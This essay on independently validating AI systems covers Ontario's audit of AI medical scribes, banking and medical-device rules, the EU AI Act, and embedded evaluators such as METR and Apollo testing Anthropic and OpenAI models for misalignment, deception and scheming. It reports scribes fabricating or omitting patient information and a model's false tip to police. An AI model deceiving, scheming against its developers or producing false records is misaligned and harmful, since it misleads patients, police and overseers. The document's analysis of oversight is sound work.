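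Ontario's government replied that the errors had occurred during testing, not in patient care. More than 5,000 physicians were in the programme, with no reported harm to patients, according to Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find* (2026). The reply is partly fair, because the evaluators graded raw drafts, and a doctor who reads a draft carefully may correct a wrong drug before signing. But the lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, because many errors go unnoticed or unreported. The programme also did not require doctors to confirm in the software that they had checked each note. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian research organisation, considers the inaccuracies a manageable risk as long as buyers are disciplined and people review the notes. Neither condition is safe to assume, given how this procurement went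 and how easily doctors stop reading drafts.

Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future and to require bias test results, and said it would "consider" live demonstrations. It refused to give accuracy and security more weight, saying that its mandatory and technical criteria together already gave them enough. A minimum score matters more than the weight, because a vendor that falls below it can't make up the difference with points for something else, such as having an office in Toronto.

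### What two conversations can show

A failure in one recording proves that the product can fail in that way, so the hospital doesn't need a large sample to ask a vendor why its scribe wrote down the wrong drug. When 12 of 20 products make the same kind of mistake on the same two recordings, buyers have good reason to test every product on drug names.

Two recordings are too few to show how often any one product fails. If a scribe gets the drug wrong in one of two conversations, its true error rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 99%. Pooling the vendors' results does not help much, because the 40 notes come from only two conversations. One mumbled or unusual drug name could account for all 12 errors.

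Two recordings are also too few to rank the vendors. If two scribes each make a serious error in 30% of notes, independently of each other, there is an even chance that one will make at least one error over two recordings and the other will make none. A buyer who then chose the one without errors would be relying on luck, because both have the same error rate.

Finally, the test did not show how good the notes would be for patients unlike the two in the recordings. The auditors found no proper evaluation of bias, such as a check of whether notes are worse for people with certain accents. Supply Ontario's reviewers could have assessed twenty more recordings in a few days. These would have covered an interpreter, a telephone call and several accents, but would still have been too few to find a rare failure.

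### Banks: the strongest rules leave out generative AI

Ontario's evaluators could not stop an approval, a power that US banking guidance treats as part of validation. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another US bank regulator, issued this guidance, known as SR 11-7, in 2011. It centres on "effective challenge", critical analysis by objective and informed people who can find a model's limits and get it changed. According to the guidance, this depends on their incentives, competence and influence. The medical professionals in Ontario had the competence and no obvious reason to favour a vendor, but a criterion worth 4% gave them hardly any influence.

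SR 11-7 allowed a bank to use its own employees as validators instead of hiring another company, so long as they were not responsible for developing or using the model and had no stake in whether it passed. These validators still depend on the bank for funding. Government supervisors partly make up for this because they can examine the validators' work without the bank's consent.

The guidance also covered models that a bank buys. Even if the vendor keeps its methods secret, the bank has to validate the product, relying more on how it performs with the bank's own customers. The bank should also have a plan in case the vendor withdraws the model or stops supporting it. A hospital could apply both rules unchanged to its scribe.

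The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance, which replaced SR 11-7, expressly excludes generative AI and AI agents on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. It still covers other machine learning. A bank therefore has detailed guidance for the model that scores loan applications, but not for the chatbot that explains a refusal to the applicant. The bank is still expected to control the chatbot through its general risk management.

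The regulators had some reason for the exclusion, because much of the guidance assumes that a model's outputs can be compared with later outcomes, such as whether a loan was repaid, and a chatbot's explanation has no such outcome. But as a result, the most developed rules on independent validation do not apply to the systems that are hardest to validate. A bank can still choose to apply effective challenge to its chatbot, since that part of the guidance does not depend on numerical outcomes.

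### Medical devices: who has to look, and who has to report

Medical device law puts more emphasis on what happens after a sale. Manufacturers must collect evidence about how their devices perform (the monitoring duty) and tell the regulator about serious harm by a deadline (the reporting duty).

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires every manufacturer to have a system for gathering and analysing experience with its device throughout the device's life, and to write regular reports, more often for riskier devices. Great Britain introduced similar duties in June 2025. The United States relies more on complaints and incident reports. The FDA can order a manufacturer to study a device after approval, but only for certain kinds of device. Testing each new version under a change control plan is a separate task and doesn't show how doctors use the device.

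| Rules | Usual deadline for the company's report | Shorter deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | 30 days | 5 working days if urgent action is needed to prevent substantial harm to public health |
| EU and British medical devices | 15 days | 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health, 2 days for a serious threat to public health |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days | 10 days for a death, 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

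American hospitals must report a death connected with a device to both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days, and a serious injury to the manufacturer.

All these deadlines run from the day the company becomes aware of the event. If a scribe leaves out an allergy in March and a patient has a severe reaction in May, but nobody connects the two until August, the deadline runs from August. A 15-day deadline would not have made Anthropic find its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police any sooner. TNW's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* makes this point about European reporting duties, and adds that Anthropic's search showed how expensive it is to find such events. Because a company that looks less carefully will have less to report, reporting duties need to be paired with monitoring duties.

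The larger difficulty with AI scribes is that these laws may not apply to them. American law may not count a note-taking tool as a device, so a US hospital may have only its contract to rely on. In England, the National Health Service has told its organisations since April 2025 to use only scribes registered with the UK regulator as Class I devices, a policy the Auditor General of Ontario held up as an example. Registration helps by bringing the scribe under British monitoring and reporting rules. But Class I is the lowest risk class, and its manufacturers mostly declare their own compliance, so registration does not mean that an outsider has checked the notes.

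### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act extends similar duties to AI outside medicine, such as systems that screen job applicants. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. Deployers, who can supply some of this data, must monitor how the system performs, keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, and tell the provider about serious incidents immediately.

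Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider can send an incomplete first report to meet the deadline. It must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. This rule suits systems that change often, because a provider that replaces a faulty version without telling them may leave nothing to examine.

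The AI Act counts a fault as an incident only if it led to harm, directly or indirectly. Medical device law is broader and can also cover a fault that might have caused serious harm, so a manufacturer may have to report a wrong dose that a pharmacist caught in time. A provider that counted only incidents as the AI Act defines them would ignore most of the useful warnings.

These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Since Articles 72 and 73 concern only high-risk systems, they will have little practical effect before those dates. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have separately had to report serious incidents without undue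 delay since August 2025.

Even in 2028, the Act may not cover the hospital's scribe. A medical device counts as high-risk only if the device rules require an outside body to assess it, which they generally don't for the lowest class. If the scribe is high-risk, its vendor will report injuries under the device rules and only breaches of fundamental rights under the AI Act, so that it doesn't have to report the same injury twice.

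The Act also lets most providers of listed high-risk systems assess their own compliance before release, rather than requiring an independent assessment. A private certification body assesses riskier medical devices, but the manufacturer chooses and pays that body.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

No comparable law gives outsiders the right to examine the most advanced AI models from within, so outside evaluators work on terms the developers accept. In 2026, two developers let evaluators into their offices.

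The nonprofit METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026), the best known of these reviews, examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither.

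Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026, but they thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

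The reason the risk is low matters as much as the conclusion, and a reader who learned only that METR agreed with Anthropic would have missed it. Good safeguards may keep the risk low even when the next model is more capable. But if the risk is low because the models can't do much harm, each improvement makes the conclusion less reliable.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR staff were getting access similar to employees'. Anthropic's stated aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and a place to work. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require some redactions.

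OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each has its own subject and level of access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which sets out its terms in the most detail, says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what it received.

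| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Agreed separately with each. Transluce gets a handful of models, selected tests and many earlier transcripts |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for some non-public information | OpenAI can ask for it, but according to Apollo not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Publication | METR publishes its assessments and says if redactions affected them | Assessors publish their own reports and can explain how limits affected them. Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

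Transluce's full, unredacted report will also go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is outside the project but still connected with OpenAI.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under an unusual restriction quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The restriction protects OpenAI from having gossip published as fact, but it also gives the company a say over some of the most useful evidence, because employees often know about problems that no document records.

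Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and considers the four organisations good choices, but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports the first complaint. Apollo says OpenAI narrowed the pilot, and this may leave Apollo unable to reach a firm conclusion. If Apollo had not had the right to discuss the pilot's conditions, it might have had to publish an inconclusive report without explaining why.

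### Cost

Checking 3,000 notes for independent validation takes 500 hours of skilled people's time, which is a lot for one hospital. If 40 hospitals use the same scribe, they could share one large test and contribute about 12.5 hours each, but each would still need to check some notes from its own clinics.

For the largest AI companies, money is hardly the obstacle to independent validation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes one METR assessment at Anthropic that took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff about eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work. Qualified evaluators are scarcer. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that an organisation of about 35 people can't keep track of a company that employs thousands. An organisation that size can still examine a few important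 claims, as an auditor examines a sample of a company's transactions, but the sample is only useful if the auditor chooses it.

### Confidentiality

Companies and hospitals have real secrets, such as training methods and patients' recordings. Evaluators can reduce the risk of exposing them but can't remove it. METR (2026) lets only the researchers working on an evaluation see the model's outputs, and refers to unreleased models by invented animal names even in internal conversation. In 2026 attackers still stole a key that gave METR access to public models, and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

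Redaction protects secrets but withholds evidence from readers. The eleven-week assessment examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR published its main conclusions freely and listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

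That list is a good compromise because it lets readers see which conclusions they have to take on trust. They still can't check whether METR interpreted the evidence correctly, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. One remedy is to show the full evidence to a second evaluator with no connection to METR, which would be most useful when the evidence is this ambiguous.

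The case for secrecy is weaker with AI scribes. A vendor can reasonably keep its prompt confidential, but it has no comparable reason to stop a hospital from publishing how many of the scribe's notes listed a wrong drug. Hospitals should refuse contracts that forbid publishing these counts.

### Dependence on the company

Evaluators who need a company's permission may hesitate to offend it. Gyges makes the harshest version of this argument. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. It takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, but it accepts free use of their models, which is worth money. Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but Gyges objects that bank supervisors, unlike embedded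 evaluators, have legal authority.

The comparison with supervisors is too generous. METR itself acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that relying on good relations with the companies affected how it worked. But its record suggests that it is not afraid to criticise them. In its review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) found that one part did not adequately support its conclusion, and at the time it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. The October review was no less critical. METR has also secured commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it does not need the companies' money, although Gyges has doubts about the donors' connections too.

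Published criticism can't show what an evaluator chose to leave out. To reduce evaluators' dependence on the companies they assess, companies could commit to a fixed period of access that they can't end early, and publish any refusal to grant access. A regulator or an industry fund could also choose and pay the evaluators. Two hospitals can do something similar at little cost by having their clinicians grade the notes from each other's AI scribes, so long as neither hospital gains from the other's approval.

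Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that an auditor needs a precise claim and an accepted way to check it, and that AI companies do not make such claims about losing control of their models. Better contracts would not solve this, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Until there are, an outside evaluator can offer an informed opinion but not an audit in the accountant's sense. That makes open evidence more important, because other researchers can challenge an opinion only if they can see the evidence behind it. AI scribes are easier to check, since a clinician can compare a note with its recording.

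### Results that go out of date

A validation report describes the versions that the validators examined. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model, shortly before release, starts too late. Some of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened during development, when no outside evaluators were involved, and a developer's own staff may use a model long before the public can. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside the company throughout development.

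Even a report by reviewers working on site can be out of date when it is published. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public could not read this warning until nearly four months after the date it covered. METR could presumably have told Anthropic sooner, which is an advantage of working closely with a company, but regulators and customers needed to know as well.

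Validation results should expire when the system changes. An independent report on an AI medical scribe, for example, could name the exact version tested and lapse when the vendor changes the model or the prompt. The validators could keep a few hundred recordings that the vendor has never seen, run each new version on them, and have clinicians grade some of the notes. They would have to replace some recordings regularly, because the vendor may eventually work out what the test contains from repeated results, even without hearing the recordings.
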